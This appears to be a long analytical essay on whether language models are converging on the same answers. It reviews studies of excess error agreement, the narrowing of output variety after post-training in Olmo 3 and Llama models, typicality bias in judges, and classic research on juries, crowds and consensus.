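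### What the null model should be allowed to explain

There is also no limit to how complex the null model can be. Item response theory can give each model several abilities instead of one, such as separate abilities for math and reading. Jo and colleagues fitted versions with up to 64 ability dimensions. As the number rose, the excess agreement in both datasets fell towards zero.

They prove that this must happen with any family of null models once it is rich enough. Three models can produce eight patterns of right and wrong answers to a question. The core of the proof is to give each question a hidden label naming the pattern it will produce, and to set each model's chance of success to 0 or 1 to match. Given the label, every answer is certain, so the models are trivially independent. The same construction works for any number of models and any degree of similarity, including perfect copies.

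Of course, nobody would accept such labels as an explanation. But the theorem rules out a purely statistical way of choosing the null model. A better fit is no reason to prefer a richer one, because the richest always fits best and never finds any excess. The choice has to come from a view about which common causes are part of the phenomenon. Jo and colleagues offer a guideline in three steps:

1. Choose a varied and representative set of models and questions, and decide on theoretical grounds which null models are reasonable and what each may explain away.
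2. Measure excess agreement under all of them. If the conclusion is the same each time, it is defensible.
3. If the conclusions differ, look for an interpretable reason.

The conclusions differed here, so Jo and colleagues took the third step and fitted a version with two abilities to each dataset. In HELM, the models fell along a single line that closely followed overall accuracy. One ability therefore describes the data well, which would normally support the finding of little excess. But the models would also fall along a single line if they were all alike in some other respect, because no model would differ enough to reveal it. They conclude that HELM can't settle the question.

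They suggest that HELM lacks variety because it contains only closed models, but elsewhere they describe it as a mix of proprietary and open models, and it does include the Llama models. The verdict also seems too cautious about particular pairs. Question difficulty can't explain why two models give the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both get wrong, when the average pair does so on 60%. The HELM results don't settle whether models in general are too alike.

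In the Hugging Face data, the models formed two clusters that had little to do with accuracy. The clusters seemed to follow the models' origins, such as a common contributor, model family or development process. The researchers also tested whether the clusters reflected specialisation, such as one being better at math and the other at reading, but found no support for this when they broke accuracy down by type of question. A null model with two abilities would therefore treat the effect of shared origins as a second ability and hide the monoculture they were looking for. They reject it, keep the null model with a single ability, and conclude that agreement beyond what that model predicts is evidence of some monoculture.

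This argument is reasonable, but clusters that follow origins are evidence only that related models are alike, and many open models are modified copies of a few originals. The two earlier studies raised a more worrying possibility, that unrelated developers are converging on the same mistakes, and these clusters are not evidence for it.

Whether to adjust for question difficulty also depends on the purpose of the comparison. A study of whether common training methods make models alike should adjust for questions that any judge would find hard, ideally by estimating difficulty from people or very different systems, although people are an imperfect reference. Someone deciding whether to ask a second model for its opinion doesn't need this adjustment, because if both models fail on the same hard cases, the second opinion is useless there, whatever the reason.

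One example is the use of one model to grade another. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' written answers as right or wrong without an answer key. The judge Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). Across all the judges, models more similar to the judge got higher marks, and part of this effect remained after allowing for accuracy. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge accepts a wrong answer that it would have given too. A shared wrong answer inflates the mark whether it comes from common training or a tempting question.

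### Similar models that rarely all agree

These studies measure excess agreement between pairs of models, and high agreement between pairs is weak evidence of how often a whole group fails together. Suppose ten employers use ten different models to screen 100 qualified applicants, and each model wrongly rejects ten of them on average. In one version, the mistakes all fall on 20 borderline applicants, and each model independently has a 50% chance of rejecting each of them. Any two models then agree about 90 applicants on average, and the chance that all ten models reject the same person is about 2%. In another version, every model rejects the same five people plus five others at random. Two models still agree about roughly 90 applicants, but all ten employers reject those same five people.

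In *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, Gorecki and Hardt (2025) gave six prediction tasks to 50 language models, from small open ones to the leading commercial systems of the time, and worded the prompts in four ways. They looked for monoculture and also for multiplicity, in which many equally accurate models give a person different results for no good reason. They found some evidence of each, but neither was dominant. The models were similar, but they rarely all shut out the same person.

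This fits the first version of the example better than the second. It is also compatible with the results of Kim and colleagues, since the average pair of models can share many errors while at least one of 50 models usually disagrees with the rest. A person who deals with only three or four decision-makers is less likely to encounter one that disagrees. Rewording the prompt also changed some of a single model's predictions, so two employers using the same model might still decide differently. That would give a rejected applicant a second chance, though not obviously a fair one if it depends on how a prompt is worded.

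### Free text has no agreed null model

Everything above relies on questions with a fixed list of options and an answer key. For short written answers, Goel and colleagues suggest counting two answers as the same if the strings match, and setting the expected agreement to $p_1p_2$, assuming that independent models will almost never write the same wrong answer. Two models that are each 90% accurate would then be expected to agree 81% of the time. But some wrong answers are more likely than others. Someone who doesn't know the capital of Australia will probably say Sydney, so even independent judges would sometimes make the same error.

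Open-ended prompts have no correct answer, so accuracy can't provide a baseline for how often independent judges should agree. For single-word answers, a possible substitute is each word's frequency in ordinary text, which Parikh used. This baseline is crude, because people asked to name a tree don't draw from all mentions of trees in print, and an oak may be a more typical tree than its frequency suggests.

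Nobody has established a suitable null model for longer texts. Jo and colleagues suggest converting each text into an embedding and treating the embeddings from different language models as independent after accounting for factors such as topic, style and strategies of argument, but they acknowledge that it isn't clear how to specify these factors. The theorem about rich null models makes the choice especially awkward here, because a text has so many features that could count as background. If the null model accounts for the popularity of rivers as a metaphor for time, two language models that both write about rivers will show no excess agreement. Without that adjustment, even two people who have never met could appear to have copied each other.

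## How much of a fall in variety is the removal of errors?

Nobody has a good way to calculate how alike free-text answers ought to be, but researchers can often look at which answers have disappeared. Suppose a model gets the same request sixteen times and gives ten good answers and six bad ones. Its answers will become less varied if training removes the six bad ones, but also if training replaces nine of the good ones with copies of the tenth.

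Some researchers think the fall in variety after post-training is mainly the loss of bad answers, while others think many good alternatives disappear too. Removing errors can't be the whole explanation, because models also converge on questions where every answer is correct. Parikh studied models whose developers release intermediate versions and found that supervised fine-tuning was the largest single step towards the answers most other models give, such as "oak" for a tree.

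### The case for quality control

In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) argue that post-training removes little of value. They compared the base version of Llama 2 7B, a small and now old Meta model, with the chat version Meta made from it. They used 434 yes-or-no questions on disputed topics, such as whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's Ark, and 50 open requests, such as how to manage time better.

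The chat model's answers were more alike but much better. On the disputed questions, the average vocabulary overlap between two answers rose from 0.17 to 0.36 (on a scale from 0 to 1), while GPT-4's ratings of helpfulness rose from 2.21 to 4.78 out of 5. The average answer also grew from 37 words to 412.

Lake and colleagues think one long answer from the chat model combines the useful points that the base model spread over several short ones. They borrow the terms "distributional pluralism", where different answers give different views, and "Overton pluralism", where a single answer sets out the range of reasonable views.

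To check whether the chat model had lost anything useful, they drew five answers from the base model for every answer from the chat model. GPT-4 rated how helpful each base answer was and how much of its content the chat answer covered. On the open requests, base answers with new information tended to be unhelpful, and helpful ones mostly repeated what was in the chat answer.

The base model's answers were so poor that there were few good ones for the chat model to omit, so a comparison with better answers from the same base model is more convincing. Lake and colleagues obtained these by showing the base model a few sample questions with good answers before each request, which makes it behave more like an assistant without further training. This raised its helpfulness on the open requests from 3.08 to 4.34, and the chat model's answers covered these better answers more fully than they had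 covered the poor ones.

GPT-4 also sorted the answers to the disputed questions by stance. The base model mostly answered yes or no, while the chat model usually presented both sides and did so consistently across five attempts.

The last experiment tested whether post-training adds anything. Lake and colleagues gave the base model examples of the chat model's answers, along with a summary of the answer they wanted. On the open requests, the base model's best imitations were about as similar to the chat model's answers as those answers were to one another (0.33 against 0.34). On the disputed questions, they were slightly less similar (0.31 against 0.36). The base model could therefore already produce such answers, although the summary revealed much of what to write. The experiment provides little evidence about what post-training removes.

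Lake and colleagues' argument is a good one for questions whose answers can be combined. Someone who asks about a controversy is usually better off with both sides than with just a yes. But a story can't combine five plots the way an explanation can combine five points. Even with explanations, a group may lose something that no individual notices. If everyone reads the same summary, they all miss whatever it leaves out, whereas people who had read different short answers could have corrected one another. The evidence comes from small models answering in English, and the researchers acknowledge that their method can't detect views missing from the base model.

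### Variety among the correct answers

Quality-filtered diversity is variety measured only among outputs that pass a test of correctness or quality. It suits tasks with checkable answers. A researcher draws several outputs per prompt, measures the variety among all of them, discards the wrong ones and measures again. Doing this before and after training gives an estimate of how much of the fall persists among correct outputs:

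$$\text{share that persists} = \frac{D_c^{\text{before}} - D_c^{\text{after}}}{D_a^{\text{before}} - D_a^{\text{after}}}$$

Here $D_a$ is the mean pairwise distance among all outputs and $D_c$ is the mean pairwise distance among the correct ones.

Suppose variety among all outputs, $D_a$, falls from 0.30 to 0.10, and variety among correct outputs, $D_c$, falls from 0.18 to 0.08. The total fall is 0.20 and the fall among correct outputs is 0.10, so half of the fall remains when only correct outputs are counted. The other half came from wrong answers disappearing.

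Counting pairs shows why this makes sense. Suppose eight of the sixteen outputs were correct before training and fifteen are correct afterwards. Sixteen outputs form 120 pairs, and before training 28 of these consisted of two correct outputs. Those 28 had an average distance of 0.18, and the overall average was 0.30, so the other 92 must have averaged about 0.34. If training had turned seven wrong outputs into correct ones without changing either group's average, 105 pairs would average 0.18 and 15 would average 0.34, for an overall average of 0.20. Fewer errors therefore account for the fall from 0.30 to 0.20, and greater similarity among the outputs accounts for the fall from 0.20 to 0.10. The two calculations won't always match this closely.

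### The Olmo 3 results

Karouzos and colleagues applied this method to Olmo 3. They tested 13 versions of the model on 15 tasks, with 16 outputs per prompt. Apart from the base model, the versions belong to three lines of post-training.

| Line | Training | Variety kept at the end, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Think | Fine-tuning on worked reasoning from two other models, then preference training, then rewards for checkable answers | 38% |
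| Instruct | Further fine-tuning of the fine-tuned Think model on answers from more sources, then the same kinds of stages | 34% |
| RL-Zero | Rewards only, applied directly to the base model | 93% |

The Think line lost most of its variety during fine-tuning. The Instruct line lost 38% of the base model's variety in fine-tuning, another 23% of it in preference training and 5% in the reward stage. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the training data affect when the loss happens. This may explain why other researchers have blamed different stages. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), Liu found that fine-tuning preserved variety and that preference training reduced it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) adds that fine-tuning can leave a model either more or less varied than the data it is meant to imitate, depending on the model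 and the dataset.

Think models write out their reasoning before they answer. When Karouzos and colleagues suppressed this reasoning, accuracy on the school arithmetic problems fell from 93% to 75%, but the answers on most tasks did not become more varied. The loss of variety therefore seems to come from what the models learned in training rather than from the reasoning format. The RL-Zero models kept their variety but solved only 50–61% of the arithmetic problems.

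Six of the fifteen tasks have outputs that a program can check. The table shows how much of the fall in variety persists among correct outputs. It gives both the share reported in the paper and the share calculated by applying the formula above to the published averages for the base and finished models.

| Task | Reported share | Share from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval: requests with checkable constraints, such as a length limit | 83.4% | 91–95% |
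| Three sets of math problems | 57–64% | 60–71% |
| MBPP: short Python programs | 38% | 62–65% |
| HumanEval: Python functions | under 10% | about 10% (Instruct) |

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the fall in variety is partly the removal of errors and partly a loss of variety among correct answers, in proportions that depend on the task. On HumanEval, nearly all the lost variety was among programs that didn't work, while on IFEval most of it was among replies that met the constraints.

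The paper gives no formula for its shares, and the MBPP figure may be wrong. Calculated from the published averages, the persisting share for the Instruct line is 62%, which leaves 38% for the removal of errors. The paper may have reported the wrong one of these two shares. If so, more than half of the narrowing on MBPP happened among working programs, and the contrast between the two sets of programming problems is larger than the paper suggests.

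### How reliable is the split?

The method can compare correct answers only where a model gives at least two. According to one of the paper's tables, the base model solved 23 of the 164 HumanEval problems (14%) at least once in sixteen attempts, though another table implies a higher success rate. The finished models solved more than 95%. So the base model's figure for variety among correct programs comes from a few problems, presumably easy ones, while the finished models' figure covers nearly the whole test. Easy problems may have fewer different solutions. If they do, the base model's correct programs look less varied than they would have on the full set, and the true persisting share could be well above 10%.

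The result also depends on how strict the filter is. HumanEval runs each program against tests, so a program that does the wrong thing fails. The IFEval check is much looser because it covers only the stated constraints. A dull or irrelevant reply of the right length counts as correct, and if training removes such replies, the method counts that as a loss of variety among correct answers. So the 83.4% figure probably overstates how many good alternatives disappeared.

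The measured distance among correct answers also includes differences that few users care about. On the school arithmetic problems, that distance fell from 0.135 for the base model to 0.050 for the finished Think model. Some of the fall may come from a loss of solution methods, and some may come from the finished model laying out every solution in one format. Embeddings can't reliably separate the two.

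For programs, Karouzos and colleagues also used embeddings designed for code and compared program structure. The measures suggest different losses of variety among the correct programs.

| Average distance between correct programs | Base | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, code embeddings | 0.168 | 0.126 | 0.142 |
| HumanEval, program structure | 0.590 | 0.531 | 0.593 |
| MBPP, code embeddings | 0.310 | 0.130 | 0.118 |
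| MBPP, program structure | 0.927 | 0.590 | 0.693 |

On MBPP, the Think model's correct programs are 58% less varied than the base model's by code embeddings and 36% less varied by structure. On HumanEval, the Instruct model's correct programs are 15% less varied than the base model's by code embeddings but no less varied by structure. The structural change looks larger in the paper's text because it contrasts Think's 0.53 on HumanEval with the base and RL-Zero models' 0.89 on MBPP. When the models are compared on the same problems, structural variety falls slightly on HumanEval and by a large amount on MBPP.

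Memorization may also explain part of the narrowing. HumanEval, IFEval and two of the math sets overlap noticeably with some of Olmo's post-training data. For HumanEval, the overlap reaches 30% of the text in one dataset. A model that has seen a standard solution may repeat it. Karouzos and colleagues say that the tasks without such overlap show the same pattern, but most of the tasks in the split do overlap, so memorization is a greater concern here than for the averages over all fifteen tasks.

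### Wrong answers can be useful too

Variety among wrong answers sometimes has value, though the split treats it as worthless. On a set of algebra problems, the finished Think model without its reasoning and one of the RL-Zero models were both right about 49% of the time. Taking the most common of sixteen answers raised accuracy by 7 points for the Think model and 15 points for the RL-Zero model. Karouzos and colleagues point out that the RL-Zero model's correct solutions were about twice as varied as the Think model's.

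That can't be the direct cause, because all correct solutions to such a problem end in the same answer and therefore count as votes for the same answer. Voting works when wrong answers are scattered, so that none of them gets more votes than the right one. The variety among the RL-Zero model's correct solutions is probably a sign that its errors were more scattered too. If so, a model can become less accurate under voting when its errors become more alike, even if it makes no more of them.

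Variety also helps when someone can test each attempt and keep one that works. The base model solved 23.9% of the MBPP problems on a single attempt and 54.0% within sixteen. The finished Instruct model started much higher, at 37.8%, but reached only 53.2%. For a programmer with good tests and time to run them on sixteen attempts, the base model was about as useful. The finished Think model beat both, with 44.1% on one attempt and 58.0% within sixteen, so these results aren't a general argument against post-training.

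Voting lowered every model's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Karouzos and colleagues blame the loss of variety, but their figures don't support that explanation very well. Accuracy fell from 8.6% to 6.9% for the finished Think model, but it also fell from 10.0% to 8.6% for the base model and from 12.2% to 8.2% for one of the RL-Zero models, whose answers were still varied. The finished Instruct model, with answers nearly as uniform as Think's, lost only 0.1 points. Voting fails whenever a model gives a misconception more often than the truth, which can happen even when its answers are varied.

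### More good answers, and more duplicates

A user who asks for ideas may care less about how alike the good answers are than about how many different ones there are. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula and colleagues measured what they call effective semantic diversity, which in its simplest form is

$$\frac{\text{number of different acceptable outputs}}{\text{number of outputs}}$$

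To apply this to code, the researchers turned 108 competition problems into open-ended prompts that described only the input format and asked for a function that did something with the input. They drew 32 programs per prompt from base and post-trained Llama models. A program was acceptable if it ran without errors and returned something on every test input. Two programs counted as the same if they returned identical results on all the inputs.

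Suppose a base model writes 32 programs. Only 8 run, but each does something different, so the model scores 8/32, or 0.25. After preference training, 24 of the 32 programs run, but they do only 15 different things. The score rises to 15/32, or 0.47, although the working programs now include nine duplicates and previously included none.

Shypula and colleagues found that preference-trained models had more effective diversity than base models or models with only supervised fine-tuning, even though they looked less varied on measures that ignored quality. Among working programs alone, the preference-trained models produced more duplicates than the models with only supervised fine-tuning, but the increase in working programs more than made up for this.

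Someone who wants as many usable programs as possible from 32 attempts should choose the preference-trained model, but its duplicates matter more when many people each ask once and keep the first program that works. In the invented example, if the base model's eight working programs are equally likely, two of its users would get the same program 12.5% of the time. If the trained model's nine duplicates were all copies of one program, that program would make up 10 of the 24 that run, and two users would get the same program about 20% of the time.

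A comparison at 32 attempts may favour the preference-trained model more than one at several thousand would, because a model with few duplicates among its good outputs keeps producing new ones as attempts increase.

The standard for acceptable code was also low. A function that always returned zero would have passed. The comparisons between models used a pairwise version of the score that counts a working program and a failing one as different. A set of 16 copies of one working program and 16 failures would score 0.52, while 32 copies of the working program would score 0. Some of the improvement may therefore come from having more pairs with one success and one failure. The result for duplicates doesn't have this problem because it leaves out the failures.

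### When the judge prefers typical answers

Stories have no answer key, so their quality has to be judged. The judge was GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, which preferred the finished Olmo models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. The effective number of different stories fell from 6.9 for the base model to about 2.6 for the finished models, but variety in wording rose. An adjusted count of different word sequences went from 0.23 to 0.80 for the Think model, perhaps because base models often repeat phrases.

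The win rate doesn't show how many of the 6.9 stories were worth keeping. Some of that variety was probably incoherent text. The RL-Zero models kept almost all of the variety, and the judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time. But some of it may have been good plots told badly, and a model could in principle have kept those while improving the prose. The Instruct line hints at how much variety was lost with the last improvements. After fine-tuning alone, it already won 93% of comparisons, with an effective number of 3.2 stories. The later stages raised the win rate to 97% and reduced the number of stories to 2.6.

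A further problem arises if the judge tends to prefer typical answers, because sameness then counts as quality. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* describes research by Zhang and colleagues (not the team behind NoveltyBench) that found this preference, called typicality bias, in people. Annotators tended to favour answers that were more likely under a base model, even when the answers were equally correct. More data doesn't remove the bias, because a reward model that learns people's preferences perfectly learns the bias too.

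Some simple math shows how a mild bias can cause a large narrowing. Preference training usually balances a reward against a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. If $\pi_0(y)$ is the starting model's probability of output $y$, $r(y)$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, then the ideal result of training is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the reward is the output's true quality $q(y)$ plus a bonus for being typical, $\alpha \log \pi_0(y)$. Substituting this gives

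$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)^{1+\alpha/\beta}\, e^{q(y)/\beta}$$

Suppose two equally good plots start with probabilities of 60% and 40%. Without the bonus, these probabilities stay the same. With $\alpha = 0.4$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the exponent is 5, and the more typical plot rises to $0.6^5/(0.6^5 + 0.4^5)$, or 88%. The other falls to 12%, even though it is just as good.

*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* describes typicality bias as a root cause of such narrowing. The bias is a plausible cause of the narrowing that occurs during preference training, but it can't be the only cause, because Olmo's Think line lost most of its variety during fine-tuning, before any preference training.

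Language-model judges and reward models seem to have a similar bias. Parikh credits Jiang and colleagues with showing that they prefer the most common outputs. This bias may also explain why the reward model that Jain and colleagues tested preferred 42 to 6 when any number was acceptable.

If the judge of quality is biased, quality-filtered diversity can fail to show a loss of good alternatives. Suppose a base model writes sixteen stories. Six are good and share a lighthouse plot, four are good and have four other plots, and six are bad in six different ways. After training, all sixteen are good lighthouse stories. The distance between two stories is 0 if they share a plot and 1 if they don't.

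| Base model's stories | Average distance | Share of the fall that persists |
|---|---|---|
| All sixteen | 0.88 | |
| The ten good ones, chosen by a fair judge | 0.67 | 76% |
| Seven, chosen by a judge who rejects three of the four unusual plots | 0.29 | 33% |

By the fair judge's ratings, most of the fall in variety is a loss of good stories. The biased judge classed three good stories as bad, so most of the same fall looks like quality control.

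This weakens some of the evidence for quality control more than the rest. Lake and colleagues used GPT-4 to decide which of the base model's answers were helpful, so unusual but useful answers may have received low ratings. Shypula and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini for their tests on stories, where preference-trained models also came out ahead. Their code results don't have this weakness, because a program runs or fails regardless of how typical it is. Neither do the Olmo results for math and code.

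Typicality bias is unlikely to explain all of a 97% win rate against a base model that often writes poorly. Preferring typical answers also isn't always a mistake. When two answers are equally correct, the more conventional one can be easier to follow, which is a good reason to choose it if a reader wants one clear explanation. But a rater who sees only one or two answers at a time can't notice that a whole collection has become alike.

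## When is agreement evidence of truth?

When nobody can check an answer, people often take agreement as a sign that it is right. A patient who gets the same diagnosis from three doctors will probably not see a fourth. Stopping there is sensible if the doctors examined the patient separately, but not if two of them copied the diagnosis from the first one's notes.

The Condorcet jury theorem, which the French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet published in 1785, gives conditions under which a group's verdict is reliable. It concerns a vote between two answers, one of them right. The voters must be competent, meaning that each is more likely than not to be right. They must also be independent, so that one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. If $n$ voters (an odd number) are each right with probability $p$, the majority is right with probability

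$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

With $p = 0.6$, a majority of 11 voters is right 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 is right 98%. With $p = 0.4$, a majority of 101 is right only 2% of the time, so a larger group is more likely to be wrong.

Voters who are right more than half the time on average can still be wrong more than half the time on some kinds of questions. Suppose each voter is right 90% of the time on half of the questions and 30% of the time on the other half, where a misconception tempts them. Each voter is 60% accurate overall, but a majority vote of 101 such voters would get nearly all of the first half right and nearly all of the second half wrong, for an accuracy of about 50%. Voting can lower accuracy on questions about common misconceptions in this way, as it did for the Olmo models.

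### Ten judges who count as two

Independence comes in degrees. Suppose $n$ judges each estimate a number, their estimates all have variance $\sigma^2$, and every pair of estimates has correlation $\rho$. The variance of the judges' average is then

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\bigl(1 + (n-1)\rho\bigr)$$

The average of $m$ independent estimates would have variance $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal and solving for $m$ gives the effective number of judges:

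$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Ten judges with a correlation of $\rho = 0.5$ provide about as much information as 10/5.5, or 1.8, independent ones. Adding more hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed $1/\rho$, so even a thousand such judges would be equivalent to just under two independent ones.

*Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) uses the same formula for panels of language models that judge other models' outputs, where $\rho$ is the average correlation between the judges' records of right and wrong verdicts. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applies it to nine models from seven families answering questions about what short texts imply. The nine counted as 2.0 to 2.5 independent judges, which implies an average correlation of about 0.33 to 0.44. Their majority vote was 8 to 22 percentage points less accurate than it would have been with independent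 judgments. Judges beyond the fifth added very little.

Choosing judges from different providers may not help much. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that such judges were about as correlated as judges from the same provider. The most informative combination it tested mixed leading commercial models with models whose weights are public.

The effective number is a useful warning, but it doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be. It also averages over all questions, but *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* points out that an extra check can be valuable on only a small, identifiable set of them. If a panel splits five to four, one more source of evidence may change the verdict, even if that source usually agrees with the panel.

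The formula also misses errors that push every estimate in the same direction. Suppose ten bathroom scales all read two kilograms too high, apart from small, independent random errors. Their effective number is ten, and averaging them removes most of the random error, but the average is still two kilograms too high.

### Three ways to stop disagreeing

An identity that Scott Page popularised in a 2007 book relates a crowd's accuracy to its variety. If $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are the estimates, $\bar{x}$ is their average and $\theta$ is the truth, then

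$$(\bar{x} - \theta)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i - \theta)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2$$

The squared error of a crowd's average estimate equals the average individual squared error minus the variance of the estimates. Suppose the truth is 100 and four people guess 80, 90, 120 and 130. Their average individual squared error is 450 and the variance is 425, so the crowd's squared error is 25. This matches the crowd's average of 105, which is off by 5.

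Now suppose the four talk and settle on a single number.

| Estimates | Average individual squared error | Variance | Crowd's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80, 90, 120, 130 | 450 | 425 | 25 |
| All at 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All at 105 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| All at 120 | 400 | 0 | 400 |

The variance falls from 425 to zero each time, so the fall alone doesn't show whether a group has found the truth or moved away from it. If everyone settles on 120, the average individual is slightly more accurate than before, but the crowd's squared error is sixteen times larger.

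The identity does not imply that more variety makes a crowd more accurate, though people sometimes read it as proof of that. If the guesses had been 60, 90, 120 and 150, the variance would have been 1,125 and the average individual squared error 1,150, but the crowd's squared error would still have been 25.

### Guessing with other people's guesses in view

Two well-known experiments tested what happens when members of a crowd see one another's estimates, and their results seem to conflict. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) put 144 students in Zurich into groups of twelve. The students answered six questions about Switzerland, such as the length of its border with Italy, five times each, and were paid for accuracy. On two questions they learned nothing about the others' answers, on two they saw the group's average after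 each round, and on two they saw every answer after each round.

Switzerland registered 198 murders in 2006, but the students' first guesses averaged 838 because a few were far too high. The researchers therefore used the geometric mean, an average taken on a logarithmic scale, which was 174.

When students saw other people's answers, the variance of their guesses fell sharply, but the crowd's error did not fall significantly. The truth also tended to lie closer to the edge of the range of guesses, so the range became a worse guide for an outsider. Yet these students became more confident than those who had not seen others' answers.

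Page's identity implies that if the variance fell and the crowd's error stayed about the same, the students' individual errors must have shrunk on average. *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, Becker's doctoral thesis (2018), reports that a later reanalysis of the data confirmed this. Some students may still have moved further from the truth. As in the case where everyone settles on 105, individual answers improved on average, but anyone averaging the twelve answers gained little or nothing.

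In *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) found that the crowd could improve too. They recruited 1,360 people online for questions such as how many sweets were in a jar or what percentage of a crowd wore hats. Everyone answered each question three times. In thirteen groups of 40, each person saw the average guess of four others between rounds. In another thirteen groups of 40, one person was at the centre, and the other 39 saw only that person's guess. The remaining 320 people revised their guesses alone.

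In the groups without a centre, the spread of the guesses fell by 43% and the average individual error by 23%. The error of the group average fell by about 10%, from 0.70 to 0.62 standard deviations of the first guesses. This improvement was modest, but Becker and colleagues found it in 12 of the 13 groups.

The explanation seems to be that people with better first guesses changed them less. Suppose the true value is 100, and four people who guessed 80, 90, 120 and 130 learn that their average is 105. The most accurate stays at 90. The two who were off by 20 move halfway to the average, to 92.5 and 112.5, and the least accurate moves all the way to 105. The new average is 100. The variance has fallen from 425 to about 84, and the average has become more accurate because the better guessers had more influence on it.

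The groups with a central person moved towards that person's guess. They became more accurate when the guess and the truth were on the same side of the group's average, and less accurate otherwise.

The two experiments' findings conflict less than their titles do. Becker argues that the Zurich experiment was too small to detect an improvement of this size. Lorenz and colleagues did find that the crowd's error fell slightly, especially among students who saw the average. They attribute this to the skewed guesses: the geometric mean was too low on all six questions, and seeing the much higher ordinary average pulled it upwards. Becker and colleagues also measured the crowd's answer differently, using the ordinary average and the median.

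More generally, the best pattern of influence within a group depends on how the first guesses are distributed. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants. When the guesses roughly followed a bell curve, groups did better if influence was spread evenly. When a few guesses were far too high, groups did better if some members had more influence than others. A few extreme guesses can badly distort a simple average, but a single influential member is unlikely to have made one of them.

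Influence helps if the confident people, who won't change their answers, are usually right, but some questions attract confident wrong answers. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* distinguishes this trickiness from difficulty and reports that a group's final accuracy depended strongly on it.

### What would explain the agreement?

An outsider usually can't apply Page's identity, because it requires knowing the truth. Philosophers have asked what someone can infer from a consensus alone. In *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013), Boaz Miller argues that a consensus probably reflects knowledge when knowledge is the best explanation of it. The agreement could instead come from luck, from a bias or misleading evidence that everyone shares, or from reasons that would have led people to agree whether or not the claim was true. His example is a 1956 report on atomic radiation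 by leading American geneticists, who hid major disagreements about safe doses partly because they worried that physicists would otherwise take over the subject.

Alvin Goldman proposed that when one person already believes a claim, a second person's agreement adds evidence only if the second person is more likely to agree if the claim is true than if it is false. Followers who accept whatever their guru says therefore add no evidence. Miller thinks this test focuses too much on individuals, because scientists often reach better conclusions by relying on one another's results and criticising one another's arguments.

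Aviezer Tucker (2003) applied a similar idea to groups. As Miller reports, Tucker held that shared knowledge is the best explanation of a consensus under three conditions:

- The consensus is uncoerced. Soviet biologists who rejected Trofim Lysenko's theory risked the Gulag, so their agreement was poor evidence for it.
- The group is uniquely heterogeneous, which means that no shared interest, ideology, bias or other irrelevant property could explain the agreement.
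- The group is large enough to make accidental agreement unlikely.

Miller, drawing on Miriam Solomon, objects that different groups can make the same mistake for different reasons. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, doctors agreed that excess stomach acid caused peptic ulcers. An influential paper by a prominent scientist had seemed to refute the rival theory that bacteria caused them. Physiologists thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to survive, and drug companies earned more from long-term antacid treatment than they would have from a single course of antibiotics. These influences were largely separate, but they all favoured the same wrong answer.

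Tucker replies that many separate biases are very unlikely to produce complete agreement. Miller answers that a real consensus is rarely complete. If each of 100 people has an independent 95% chance of accepting a claim, all 100 will accept it less than 1% of the time, but more than 90 will accept it about 97% of the time.

Miller proposes three conditions, which a consensus can meet to varying degrees. Social calibration requires the members to share standards of evidence and basic concepts, so that they are agreeing about the same thing. Apparent consilience of evidence requires different lines of evidence that all seem to support the claim. Social diversity requires the members to differ in background and interests, because a single interest can lie behind evidence that looks varied. For example, several kinds of study might all suggest that passive smoking is harmless, but they would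 be much weaker evidence if tobacco companies had paid for them all.

### Models that have read the same text

Language models could meet some of these conditions more easily than others. Tucker's first condition excludes coerced agreement because coerced people would agree even if the claim were false. Training can have the same effect on models, even though they can't be threatened with imprisonment. If developers reward their models for taking a certain position, the models' agreement on it mostly reflects the reward.

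Unique heterogeneity is harder to achieve because models from different companies learn from overlapping collections of text, and some learn from other models' answers. These shared sources could explain agreement without knowledge, but they matter much more for some questions than others. If ten models name the same inventor of a machine, they may all be repeating one popular mistake. If they get the same result for a newly written sum, copying is a poor explanation because the answer isn't in their training text, although they could still share a faulty method. Adding more models does little to meet the size condition if their errors are highly correlated.

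Miller's conditions give a similar result. Models trained on the same text probably share enough vocabulary and standards to count as calibrated. The text may also contain many lines of evidence, as it does for the harm done by smoking, but researchers produced that evidence, and models that only repeat their conclusion add none of their own. Models might add new lines of evidence if one ran a calculation, another searched court records and a third analysed new measurements. Social diversity would remain a problem, because a few companies build the leading models from text that over-represents wealthy, English-speaking populations.

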